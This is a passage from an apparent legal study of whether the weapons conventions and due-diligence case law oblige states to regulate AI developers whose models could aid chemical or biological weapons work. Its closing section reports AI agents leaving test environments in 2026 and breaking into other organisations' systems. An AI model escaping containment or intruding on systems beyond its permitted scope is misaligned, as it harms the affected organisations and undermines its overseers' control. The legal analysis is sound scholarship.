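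The duty in subparagraph (c) covers only individuals, not companies. According to the American commentary, this was a compromise with states that opposed giving the treaty's rules any reach abroad, and it also reflected the greater room for dispute over a company's nationality. The negotiators also failed to agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent that a company it partly owns develops in another country. In other articles, they avoided the problem by attaching jurisdiction and control to places. If an AI developer has offices and data centres in several countries, Article VII therefore does not oblige its home state to regulate what it does abroad. However, a company that trains a model in State A and decides there to release it acts on State A's territory, even if all its users are abroad.

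Article IV of the BWC requires states to "prohibit and prevent", whereas Article VII of the CWC uses "prohibit" and "not permit" and never mentions prevention. This difference could matter for AI. A government could argue that it complies with the CWC once it has a suitable law with penalties, whether or not anyone obeys it. The American commentary describes a stricter obligation to take "affirmative steps to prevent" private people and companies from engaging in banned activities. That reading is sensible, since a state that never enforced its law would hardly be implementing its obligations. Even so, the text of the BWC gives firmer support for rules that apply before any crime has occurred.

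### When a company's help becomes assistance

The CWC is stronger on assistance than the BWC, whose Article IV does not mention assistance. Under Article I(1)(d), a state must never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to engage in a banned activity. Article VII(1)(a) extends the bans on states to private persons, so each party must forbid its companies to give such help. The OPCW applies the treaty this way, and the OPCW staff's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) states that national law should bar people and companies from doing anything that Article I(1) prohibits states from doing, with penal sanctions for violations.

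It is less clear when an AI developer would be assisting someone. The words "in any way" suggest that the form of the help does not matter, so instructions from a model could count as assistance, as a delivery of chemicals could. But the treaty does not specify what the helper must know. Aum Shinrikyo bought equipment for its sarin plant on the open market. If knowledge were irrelevant, every firm that sold it the equipment would have assisted in making a chemical weapon. States probably did not intend this, and the neighbouring words "encourage" and "induce" suggest that the helper has some idea of what the other person is doing.

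On this reading, State A must have a law that punishes an AI developer for knowingly helping a customer make a nerve agent. A general ban on assisting with chemical weapons would be enough, even if it did not mention AI. State A would not have to punish a developer merely because a stranger later misused its model.

A harder case is a company that releases a model unchanged after its own tests show that the model gives substantial help with chemical weapons. The company knows about the danger but not about any particular user. A state could choose to treat the release as reckless assistance. It is much harder to show that the CWC requires the state to do so, because the treaty does not specify what state of mind assistance requires, and the parties do not appear to have agreed on a standard for this kind of case.

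### The duty to ensure peaceful use in Article VI(2)

Beyond a ban, Article VI(2) requires each party to adopt "the necessary measures to ensure" that toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) are developed, produced, acquired, kept, transferred and used only for permitted purposes (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article VI*). This duty covers all toxic chemicals, including those not on any of the treaty's three lists, known as schedules.

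"Ensure" in Article VI(2) is at least as demanding as the BWC's "prevent", and a state cannot satisfy it with criminal law alone. The rest of Article VI requires states to declare certain chemicals and plants and open them to inspection. If the CWC had bound Japan in 1994, its compliance with Article VI(2) would have depended on whether the authorities had done enough to find a sarin plant that took the cult over a year to build.

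Article VI(2) is difficult to apply to AI because it concerns chemicals on the state's territory or in places under its jurisdiction or control. In the case of State A's model and State B's private group, the toxin was in State B, so State B had to take measures against the group. State A had no dangerous chemical to control. It might help to argue, as under the BWC, that State A's own residents could use the model too, so rules for developers would be one means of ensuring that nobody in State A misuses chemicals. This reading is possible because the article leaves the choice of means open, but every specific measure in Article VI deals with chemicals or the plants that handle them.

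In practice the OPCW reads this broad sentence fairly narrowly. When its staff check whether states comply with Article VI(2), they look for a system of control over the scheduled chemicals, especially rules that make companies report imports and exports. They do not ask whether the state controls software or technical advice. A reluctant government could also cite Article VI(11), which requires states to avoid hampering economic development and the international exchange of scientific information for permitted purposes.

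### Necessary measures and a company that makes no chemicals

The CWC's rules can apply to companies that do not manufacture chemicals. A firm that only imports and exports scheduled chemicals must report its transfers if its country has the laws that the OPCW expects. If an AI company opened its own automated laboratory, national controls would also apply to any toxic chemicals there. It is harder to say whether the duty to legislate extends to a developer that handles only information.

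The general duty at the start of Article VII is the best place to look for a duty to regulate AI, because "in particular" implies that the three subparagraphs are not a complete list. But the measures must be necessary to implement the state's "obligations under this Convention", so anyone who argues for such a duty has to identify the obligation that the rules would serve. The ban on assistance and the duty in Article VI(2) are the only serious candidates. Article VII(3) requires states to give the "highest priority" to people's safety while implementing the treaty, but according to the American commentary, this means protecting people from activities that the treaty itself requires, such as destroying old weapons.

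The CWC's parties have also gone further than the BWC's in agreeing what is necessary. In 2013 they adopted criteria that the OPCW uses to judge national laws. These "initial measures" are the minimum for a country that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants to declare:

- definitions of the treaty's main terms
- controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, including reports on imports and exports
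- a ban on the prohibited activities
- penalties for breaking the law
- application of the penal law to nationals abroad
- legal authority to issue detailed regulations
- a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other states

A government without rules for AI developers could argue that the parties have already settled the meaning of "necessary measures" and that AI is not on the list. The argument is strong and has no equivalent under Article IV of the BWC. The obvious reply is that the list is only a minimum. States with chemical weapons or declarable plants must do more, and the OPCW says the extra measures depend on each state's "specific profile and circumstances". By analogy, a country with the world's most capable AI developers might have to do more than a country with none. So far, though, the extra measures concern declarations, licences, inspections and confidentiality in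 the chemical industry.

The list dates from 2013, when no public AI model could give useful advice on chemistry, so it cannot show that the parties considered AI and decided to leave it out. The parties adopted it because they thought the previous criteria were obsolete, and they could replace it for the same reason. For now, the narrow reading of "necessary" fits Article VII better than it fits Article IV of the BWC. A state must have laws that let it punish an AI developer for knowingly assisting with chemical weapons, but the text and the agreed criteria do not clearly require it to license developers or make them test their models.

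Article VII(2) could still matter after an attempted attack, because it requires states to cooperate and to provide "the appropriate form of legal assistance" in enforcing their bans. If police in State B were investigating the private group, they might need records of its conversations with the model, which the company holds in State A. State A would have to cooperate in an appropriate way, even if it had no duty to regulate the company beforehand. That cooperation would be of little use if the group had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers.

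### How many states have the laws

Many states have yet to meet the basic duty to legislate. By 31 July 2025, 166 of the CWC's 193 parties had reported some implementing legislation to the OPCW. Of these, 130 (67% of all parties) had laws covering every initial measure, and 36 had laws covering some. The remaining 27 parties had either reported no legislation or sent no information about it. The number with complete laws has risen slowly but steadily from 107 in 2013.

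These figures rely on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 parties answered the OPCW's request for an update, and its staff generally left the status of the others unchanged. Only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation replied. Some governments told the OPCW that they lack a full overview of their own laws on the subject. The figures also measure only whether a law exists, and enforcement may have been the more serious problem in Japan.

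States have been slow to implement even a specific and binding treaty change. In November 2019 the CWC's parties agreed to add four entries, all for nerve agents, to the schedule of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had confirmed that the change applied in their national law and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not made the change or had not told the OPCW about it. States would probably be even slower to carry out an unwritten duty to regulate AI developers.

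Article VII(1)(a) imposes an obligation of result, so a state with no penal legislation is in breach on its face. Yet the OPCW helps such states rather than treating them as offenders. Its staff review draft laws, hold workshops and pair less experienced governments with others that can advise them. The overview of 2025 also records no complaint by one party against another over missing laws. Governments evidently tolerate even publicly recorded failures to legislate, which is another reason not to read much into the silence after the Aum Shinrikyo attacks.

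States could use the same reporting system to show that they regard AI rules as part of implementing the treaty. Article VII(5) requires each party to inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has taken to implement the Convention. A government that believed its AI law was necessary under Article VII would have to report it. A series of such reports would be much better evidence of a shared understanding than the AI laws themselves, because the reports would show why governments passed those laws.

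### The OPCW's work on artificial intelligence

The OPCW has taken a growing interest in AI without suggesting that Article VII already requires states to regulate developers. In June 2025 it held a workshop in Shanghai with the Chinese government, attended by 39 people from 28 states. According to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), speakers warned that AI drug-discovery tools could also help create toxic chemicals. Participants wanted the OPCW to provide technical information and training, and they discussed the importance of AI guidelines consistent with the Convention. The OPCW's staff are also studying whether AI could check draft national laws against the initial measures, but none of this work created new duties for states.

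A temporary working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board followed with a more detailed assessment in March 2026. The group had 15 members from universities, industry and the board itself. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI can reduce the time and expertise needed to plan the production of chemicals. In the past, making nerve agents required practical knowledge that chemists acquire through experience, as well as materials and equipment. AI does not remove all these obstacles, but the group thinks it can reduce some. It also found that some companies offer chemical planning tools with little or no check on who uses them.

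The working group warns that many chemicals similar to known nerve agents may be just as lethal but fall outside existing controls, and that AI could help people find them. A national law that bans only the scheduled chemicals would therefore not cover them, although the CWC's own definition of a chemical weapon would. The group also points out that authorities who watch only for purchases of chemicals and equipment may see only part of a plot if criminals plan more with AI or order experiments from a remote laboratory. The first signs of the plot may then be in a software company's records.

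The working group considered several measures that suppliers of chemical AI tools could take. They could verify users' identity and purpose before giving them access to advanced functions, install filters that block attempts to design banned chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. These ideas come partly from research on biological models, and the group does not say that the CWC requires any of them.

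The 16 formal recommendations are more modest, and most are addressed to the OPCW and its staff. Many concern the organisation's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. On industry, the group recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and try to make the companies aware of the risks. It also recommends partnerships with AI developers and a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. For governments, it proposes training and a scheme in which states with advanced AI capabilities help others. The formal recommendations do not include passing national laws on AI developers.

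These are scientific advisers' proposals, so a state that ignores them does not breach the treaty, but they could acquire legal weight indirectly. If the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's highest body, added a measure on AI to its criteria for national laws, that decision would be evidence of what the parties now think is necessary. The report might also make it harder for a government to claim later that nobody had warned it about the risk. On the main legal question, the report slightly supports the sceptics' position, because a group of experts spent a year studying AI and the CWC, recognised that models could help people make chemical weapons, and did not recommend that states require developers to do anything. However, the group's members were mostly scientists answering technical questions, and nobody had asked them to interpret Article VII.

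### Why the OPCW cannot demand an AI developer's test results

The OPCW has some of the strongest inspection powers of any arms control body, but they are tied to chemicals and physical sites. Governments must declare scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, the sites that handle them, and other plants that make large quantities of organic chemicals (above 200 tonnes for most of these plants). An AI developer with no chemical plant has nothing to declare, so the OPCW has no basis for a routine inspection of its offices.

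Even at a chemical plant, the OPCW's legal relationship is with the state. Article VI(9) requires each party to grant inspectors access to the relevant facilities, and the state then uses its national law to make the company cooperate. The CWC does not let the OPCW issue binding orders to private firms. If the OPCW asked an AI developer how a model had performed in tests on nerve agents, the company could decline to answer without breaching the treaty.

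The OPCW could ask the government instead, since Article VII(7) obliges states to cooperate with the organisation "in the exercise of all its functions". But the duty extends only as far as those functions, and the working group itself accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Under Article VIII(5), the organisation may request only the information it needs to carry out its responsibilities under the Convention. The duty to report under Article VII(5) covers the measures a government has taken, not the results of a company's tests. Other states can seek clarification or a challenge inspection if they suspect a breach, but these procedures are also directed at states.

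A government that wanted the OPCW to see such results could use its own law to require developers to test whether their models could help with chemical weapons, report the results to the National Authority and let the Authority share them with the OPCW. The CWC already has detailed rules for protecting commercial secrets, because chemical companies were worried about inspections. The OPCW could apply these rules to information from AI companies, but it would also need staff who could judge the tests. The working group recommended that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers, though mainly so that it could use AI in its own work.

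## The Bosnian Genocide judgment, the 2025 climate opinion and the standard of due diligence

A state can pass every law the OPCW looks for and still do too little to stop a private weapons programme. International courts usually judge such a failure by the standard of due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts. The weapons treaties do not use the term, and no international court appears to have applied the standard to them. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, developed most of the standard in cases about naval mines, hostages, river pollution, genocide and the climate.

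### Knowledge, means and vigilance

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without its knowledge and it had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the case. The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action on its part could prevent or reduce it.

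The Court added that a state does not necessarily know about harmful acts just because their source is on its territory. So if a company in State A releases a model and a private group in State B uses it to try to make a toxin, State A is not presumed to know what the model can do. State B would have to prove that State A knew, but State B could rely on inference, as Britain did.

The Tehran hostages case concerned what a state must do once it knows of an attack. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy and its staff while the Iranian authorities ignored urgent calls for help. The authorities had ended a similar attack in February, so they could hardly claim that they lacked the means to stop this one. In 1980 the Court held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, although it did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's own act.

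In 2010, the Court extended this reasoning to the supervision of private companies when it ruled on pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. It held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. This requires the state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor public and private operators.

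According to the International Court of Justice's press release on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina, but not its substantive duties to protect the environment. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the Court's finding of "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence. The burden of proof could be a serious obstacle for State B, because the company in State A would hold most of the evidence about the model's dangers.

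Uruguay breached a procedural treaty duty to inform a joint river commission of its plans, and the International Court of Justice (2010) held that information from the private operators was no substitute. By the same reasoning, an AI company's published safety report would not fulfil a government's own duty to inform other states. But Uruguay had accepted a specific duty to inform, and neither weapons treaty requires a state to notify others before a company releases a model.

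### The duty to prevent in Bosnia v. Serbia

The International Court of Justice (2007) gave its fullest account of a duty to prevent other people's crimes in a case about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Bosnia sued the state that is now Serbia, which had close political, military and financial ties to those forces. The Court held that the killings were genocide but were not attributable to Serbia. It also rejected the claim that Serbia was an accomplice, because nobody had conclusively shown that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men when they supported the forces. But it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide under Article I of the Genocide Convention.

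An accomplice gives positive help with full knowledge of the facts, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing, even if it isn't certain that a crime is coming. A claim that State A breached its duty to prevent is therefore much easier to prove than a claim that its government helped make a weapon.

The Court warned that it was not setting a rule for every treaty that contains a duty to prevent, because the content of such duties varies with their wording and with the acts to be prevented. Applying the judgment to the BWC or the CWC is therefore an argument by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since the Court later used its 2007 description of the duty in a case about the environment.

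According to that description, the duty is one of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide so far as possible, and it is not responsible merely because genocide occurs. It is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have contributed to prevention. The word "manifestly" gives a government some protection against judges who would simply have chosen a different policy.

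How much a state must do depends first on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. That capacity varies with distance, political and other links, and what international law allows the state to do. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Genocide Convention did. In 1993 the Court had also ordered Serbia to ensure that groups under its influence did not commit genocide.

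The state must also have been aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious risk. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević in Belgrade that he was seriously concerned about Srebrenica. An American general, Wesley Clark, later testified that Milošević claimed to have warned the Bosnian Serb commander "not to do this", although Milošević denied saying so. The Court concluded that Serbia's leadership must have seen a serious risk, even if it could not foresee the scale of the killing. Serbia could not show that it had taken any step to prevent the massacre.

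Serbia could not excuse itself by claiming to have been powerless. Under the judgment, it does not matter whether a state can prove that its best efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might succeed where one could not. State A therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the group would have found another model. It could still argue that the model added nothing to what textbooks already offered, because then no rule for its developer would meet the test of a measure that "might have contributed" to prevention.

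The International Court of Justice did consider whether Serbia's efforts would have worked when it turned to compensation. Bosnia had to show, with sufficient certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had met its duty to prevent it. Bosnia could not show this, so the Court declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded no money for this breach.

The judgment also supports the broad reading of Article IV of the BWC, on which "prevent" requires more than a criminal statute. The Court treated the duties to prevent and to punish as separate, although it accepted that punishment is one of the most effective ways to prevent crime. But the judgment could limit where Article IV applies. The Court held that Serbia had no duty to try the killers in its own courts for a massacre in Bosnia, because the Genocide Convention provides for trial in the state where the crime happened.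 Article IV has territorial wording too, unlike the duty to prevent genocide, so a court that followed the same approach might well hold that State A had no duty under Article IV to prevent a group from making a toxin in State B.

### Whether a breach must wait for a weapon

A state can breach the duty to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide. The Court based this rule on Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The duty to act begins earlier, as soon as the state learns of a serious risk of genocide or should have learned of it, but a state that ignores the risk commits no breach if no genocide follows.

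If the same rule governed all of Article IV, State A could leave its AI developers unregulated for years without breaking the treaty, provided that nobody made a biological weapon. But the events that Article IV requires states to prevent include developing, producing and acquiring a banned agent, which all come well before an attack. Since the Court dates the breach from when the prohibited act begins, such an event may already have occurred once a group starts work on a toxin, even if the work fails. Aum Shinrikyo's harmless anthrax release in 1993 would have counted as an event, although a lack of diligence by Japan would have needed separate proof.

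Failure to legislate may also be a breach in itself. Article 14(3) applies to obligations to prevent an event, and a duty to legislate is not one of these. A party that has not enacted the penal legislation required by Article VII of the CWC is already in breach, even if no one on its territory has ever tried to make a nerve agent.

Article IV of the BWC is more difficult because it combines measures and prevention in one sentence. In the Genocide Convention, states undertake "to prevent and to punish" the crime itself, whereas in Article IV they undertake to "take any necessary measures", and prevention is the purpose of those measures. This wording suggests that failing to take a necessary measure is already a breach. The practice of the Review Conferences fits that reading, since in 1986 the parties called on states without measures to act immediately and did not wait for an incident.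 A measure can be necessary even if nothing happened without it, though a government could object otherwise, because the absence of an incident may be luck. The objection would also fit poorly with a treaty meant to exclude the possibility of biological weapons completely.

The International Court of Justice's (2025) opinion on climate change supports this conclusion only indirectly. It stated that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm. This does not overrule the 2007 judgment, which held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. But it means that if Article IV separately requires a state to take measures, another state can establish a failure to take them without showing damage. The Court also held that a duty to adopt policies and measures on climate change is an obligation of result, and that a state cannot meet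 it with a policy adopted as a "mere formality". The measures must be able to achieve the goal. An AI safety law with no regulator to apply it would be open to the same criticism.

Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, offers a way to reconcile the two kinds of duty. In his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026), he argues that once a rule establishes what diligence requires in a given context, carrying out that conduct becomes the relevant result. If a treaty required governments to have dangerous models tested, a court could ask whether State A had arranged for testing without first deciding whether the duty was one of conduct or result. If it had not, State A could on this view be in breach on the day of the release. It would still be difficult to prove that the treaty required testing at all.

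### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

In 2023, after a campaign led by small island countries, the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires of states on greenhouse gas emissions. The opinion of July 2025 is not binding, but *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes it as authoritative guidance on existing duties. It is useful for thinking about AI because it concerns pollution, much of it produced by private companies that governments are supposed to regulate.

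Some governments had argued that the emissions of private companies are not attributable to states. In paragraph 428 the Court answered that this question does not arise when the complaint is that a state failed to regulate, because the complaint then concerns the state's own omission. A state may therefore be responsible if it has not made a diligent effort to limit private emissions through laws and regulation. *Doing the utmost* (2025), on Columbia Law School's climate law blog, calls this regulatory due diligence.

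Paragraph 428 of the climate opinion is probably the best authority for holding State A responsible without attributing the company's conduct to it. But the paragraph concerns the consequences of a duty to regulate that the Court had already found in climate treaties and customary law, and it does not create a similar duty for every dangerous industry.

The Court based much of its account of due diligence on a 2024 opinion by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Tribunal had observed that due diligence is particularly relevant where private persons or companies carry out most of the activity. It had also held that the duty can be highly demanding and does not depend largely on a state's discretion. The Court likewise concluded in paragraph 300 that whether a significant risk exists, and what diligence requires in response, "should be determined objectively", so a government's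 sincere belief that it has done enough is not a defence.

The Court applied this approach to the climate plans that each party to the Paris Agreement prepares. It held that states have limited discretion over the content of these plans, rejecting several governments' argument that the content was entirely up to them. States could make a similar argument about the BWC, which leaves each government to choose its own measures, and would probably get a similar answer. The comparison is imperfect because the Paris Agreement expressly calls for each plan to reflect a country's "highest possible ambition", whereas Article IV of the BWC refers only to "necessary" measures.

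A judge deciding what diligence requires would consider several factors, which the International Court of Justice set out for environmental harm:

- **Severity and probability:** the more likely and more serious the possible harm, the more a state must do.
- **Appropriate measures:** the state needs laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant in making them work.
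- **Science and technology:** the state must actively seek the information it needs to judge the risk, and should use readily available technology to reduce it. Cost can be crucial here.
- **International standards:** non-binding norms and recommended technical practices count as well as treaties.
- **Capabilities:** a rich state with strong institutions must do more than a poor one, but every state must use the means it has.
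- **Precaution:** a state may not disregard plausible signs of danger merely because the science is uncertain.
- **Risk assessment:** the state must arrange for an assessment of activities that may cause significant harm, although it has some freedom over the content.
- **Notification:** the state may have to warn and consult other states that its activities put at risk.

The Court called the resulting standard for climate change "stringent", but a stringent standard is harder to justify for AI and biological weapons. The Court relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, and these had established the danger beyond dispute. Nothing comparable yet shows how much a given AI model raises the chance of a biological attack. Oyarzábal also warns against using environmental law as a general template for due diligence, since some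 of its rules may be too closely tied to that field.

The factors themselves are easier to transfer, because any sensible test of reasonable effort would probably consider the size of the danger and the state's resources. Duties to assess risk before acting and to warn neighbours developed more specifically in environmental law, so State A could more plausibly deny that they apply to it.

### The dispute over a general duty

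Due diligence is much older than the environmental cases. *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings 2024) traces it to nineteenth-century disputes about neutral states and the protection of foreigners. Lawyers still disagree about whether states have a general duty to be diligent or must be diligent only where another rule requires it.

Neil McDonald argued in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019) that states have no general duty of due diligence. In his view, due diligence describes how well a state must perform certain obligations, so a lawyer has to identify the obligation first. Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias, writing about cyberattacks in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021), argued that the lack of a general duty matters less than it seems, because states already have a patchwork of duties to protect others. These include the *Corfu Channel* rule, the duty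 to prevent significant harm across borders, and duties under human rights law. McDonald's position is a problem for anyone who hopes to regulate AI through due diligence alone. Under Coco and Dias's approach, a lawyer still has to find a duty that fits, but has several to choose from.

The climate opinion is closer to McDonald on whether due diligence is an obligation in itself. The General Assembly's request had referred to "the duty of due diligence" as if it were one, and several participants argued that it was. On Columbia Law School's reading of the opinion, the Court treated due diligence only as the standard for assessing some other obligation, such as the duty to prevent environmental harm.

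The dispute is sharper in cyberspace, which may be the closest existing comparison to AI. In 2015, UN experts agreed on a voluntary norm under which a state should not knowingly let anyone commit wrongful acts by computer from its territory. A later group explained in 2021 that a state knows of such an act if it is aware of it or another party has notified it in good faith, and that the norm does not oblige a state to monitor all computer activity on its territory. UNIDIR reports that governments still disagree about whether any of this is binding. Since they have not agreed on a duty to stop a known cyberattack, they are unlikely to have accepted a general duty to control AI models that might help an unknown person commit a crime.

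The International Law Commission is now trying to clarify the matter. It took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work, according to its *Due diligence in international law*. In her first report (A/CN.4/792), dated March 2026, Ridings reviews the history and identifies the questions to answer. She acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes to look for elements common to all fields, possibly including cyberspace.

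Other members commented on the report in the summer of 2026. According to Oyarzábal, several of them, including Mathias Forteau, had noted that treaties rarely use the term "due diligence", although many contain similar ideas. Forteau also noted that there is no clear line between the diligence owed by states and that owed by companies. Others wanted the Commission to give weight to each state's capabilities. Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a firm position on how due diligence relates to the general law of responsibility, and asked for more evidence from different regions.

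The Commission may struggle to find a common standard. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had set up a study group on a similar question. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, described the group's aim as finding out how far the various fields share an understanding of due diligence. Oyarzábal notes that the Association discontinued the group because it had no workable method for comparing the fields.

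Much of this dispute does not matter for the weapons treaties. Article IV of the BWC and Article VI(2) of the CWC already impose duties on states, so an argument based on them does not need a general duty of due diligence. Even McDonald's approach allows a state's efforts under these articles to be judged by due diligence. Most of the argument about AI developers is therefore about how far the treaty duties extend, which no general theory of due diligence can settle.

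The dispute matters more if the treaty duties do not extend beyond a state's borders. State B may be unable to rely on Article IV because the group made its toxin outside State A. It would then have to argue that the *Corfu Channel* rule, or some wider duty to prevent harm across borders, required State A to regulate the company. State A could object that it did not knowingly allow anything unlawful and that releasing a model is not itself contrary to State B's rights. Oyarzábal observes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate companies to prevent violations abroad. This gives State B some support, but a court would still have to take a considerable step to accept its argument.

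### Judging State A's diligence

Suppose State A is a wealthy country with no rules for AI developers, and its government has never asked any of them about their test results. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that Article IV requires some control over developers and that State A had to prevent the group's work in State B. State A's responsibility then depends on whether it made reasonable efforts to do so.

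**Knowledge.** It is enough that State A should have known of a serious risk, even if it did not know about the group. It is less clear how specific the risk must be. Serbia's leaders knew which army had taken which town, whereas State A could have known only that a capable model might help an unidentified person make a weapon. After public warnings such as the OPCW working group's report of March 2026, a government can hardly deny knowing this. Such general knowledge is probably enough to require State A to find out more about the models its companies plan to release, but it would be a weak basis for requiring State A to stop a particular release.

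State A's capacity depends on which test applies. The Srebrenica case looked at influence over the likely criminals, and State A had almost none because it had no links with the group and could not lawfully send its police into State B. If the test is power over a company under its jurisdiction, as in the climate opinion, State A had considerable capacity, at least before the release. The climate opinion fits better here because State B's complaint is about the lack of rules for the company. A court could also expect more of State A than of most countries because of its wealth and expertise.

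**Severity.** The case for strict rules would be stronger if the model could help someone make a contagious pathogen, because a toxin can kill many people but does not spread from one victim to the next. Even so, the parties to both treaties regard toxin weapons as grave enough to ban outright, so State A could not easily dismiss the potential harm as minor. It would do better to argue that the harm was unlikely, which State B would have trouble refuting without evidence from tests of the model.

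**Available science.** Because there was no agreed way to test models for dangerous biological abilities, State A had considerable freedom to choose its method. But it also had a duty to seek information, so it could not rely on its ignorance if it had made no effort to find out. If there were plausible signs of danger, uncertainty was a reason to investigate. International standards might also help a court. The understandings reached at the BWC's Review Conferences are stronger as evidence of good practice than as binding commitments, although so far they concern laboratories and pathogens much more than software.

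A company that can afford to train one of the most capable models can presumably afford to test it for a few specific dangers. Requiring such tests would cost State A little and would not stop legitimate research. Banning downloadable models would cost far more, and State A could cite Article X of the BWC against a duty to do so. Cost is therefore a strong argument against a duty to prohibit releases, but only a weak one against a duty to find out what a model can do.

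State A has no rules to enforce. Its position would be little better if it required tests but never read the results. The pulp mills judgment calls for actual supervision, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant shows the danger of police being slow to use their powers.

On these assumptions State A probably failed to act with due diligence, mainly because it did not try to find out what the model could do. But if a court required a manifest failure, as in the Bosnian Genocide judgment of 2007, State A could reply that no treaty body had asked governments to test AI models and that few of its peers would have felt obliged to do so. That would be a respectable defence, though it would weaken as more governments adopted such tests.

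### When the verdict changes

A published warning about the model could decide the case. Suppose that independent researchers report, two months before the release, that a trial version gives detailed and accurate help with making the toxin. State A then knows, or should know, of a specific danger from a specific product while its regulators can still act. If it does nothing, its failure begins to look manifest. It would not necessarily have to ban the release. It could examine the evidence and either conclude on good grounds that the researchers were wrong or make the company fix the problem. But it could not ignore a credible warning just because the company disagreed with it.

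The warning would have less effect if the researchers published it after the release. State A's duty would begin when it learned, or should have learned, of the danger, and would depend on what it could still do. If the company ran the model as an online service, State A could order it to block the dangerous requests within days. If people had already downloaded the model, State A could still stop the company from distributing more copies. It could also give other governments the kind of warning that Albania failed to give in 1946.

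State A would be in a much worse position if State B's police told it about the group and asked for help while the group was still using the online service. State A would then know who was planning the crime and how to interrupt it, and would have little defence if it did nothing. This version of the example is the closest to the Tehran and Srebrenica cases. It also depends least on any rule about AI, since State A's position would be the same if the group were using a chemical supplier or a bank.

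If State A did have rules, a successful attempt would not prove them inadequate. Suppose State A required tests before release and checked a sample of the results, but the company falsified its report. State A might well have met its duty, because due diligence does not require it to guarantee that every company obeys the law. The answer could be different if officials had accepted the company's reports for years without checking them.

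The standard would also be more lenient for a small, poor country where an AI company had registered for tax reasons. The International Court of Justice accepts that a state without the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. But lack of resources is not a general exemption. The country could still require the company to report tests already done, and could ask better-equipped governments for help in understanding them.

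If the group worked in State A instead of abroad, the territorial objection would not apply. State A's duty under Article IV would no longer be in doubt, and it would have to answer for how it policed the group as well as how it regulated the company. A government's legal exposure for the same AI policy could therefore depend on where a third party misused the model. That result is hard to justify, but it follows from the treaty's wording.

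Suppose the group used models from several countries, each of which supplied part of what it needed. No government could escape responsibility simply by blaming the others, because the Court held in the climate opinion that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each state that has committed a wrongful act, even where their combined conduct caused the damage. Compensation would be harder to obtain, because State B would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between a particular government's failure and State B's loss. If the group could have obtained the same help from a textbook or from a model in a third country, State B might get only a declaration that State A had broken the law, much as Bosnia got only a declaration against Serbia.

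## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 and the rules of attribution

In July 2026 the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models entered the systems of three organisations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

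None of these incidents involved weapons. In the case of State A, a private group made the toxin with the model's help, but an agent can act without anyone choosing each step. If an agent obtained a banned toxin, a court would have to decide whose act that was. If it was the state's, the state itself may have broken the ban in Article I of the BWC or the CWC, and having reasonable rules for AI companies would be no defence.

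### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The Articles on State Responsibility list the situations in which conduct counts as a state's own. A state is not responsible for conduct outside that list unless it has accepted a wider responsibility. The UN General Assembly merely took note of the Articles in December 2001, but the International Court of Justice has treated the rules in Articles 4 and 8 as customary law.

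Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, police forces and local authorities. It applies however junior the official is, and even if the work is commercial. A government cannot avoid responsibility by giving an agency separate legal personality, or by denying official status to a body that in fact acts as part of the state. In a federal country, the acts of a province or a state such as California count as acts of the country.

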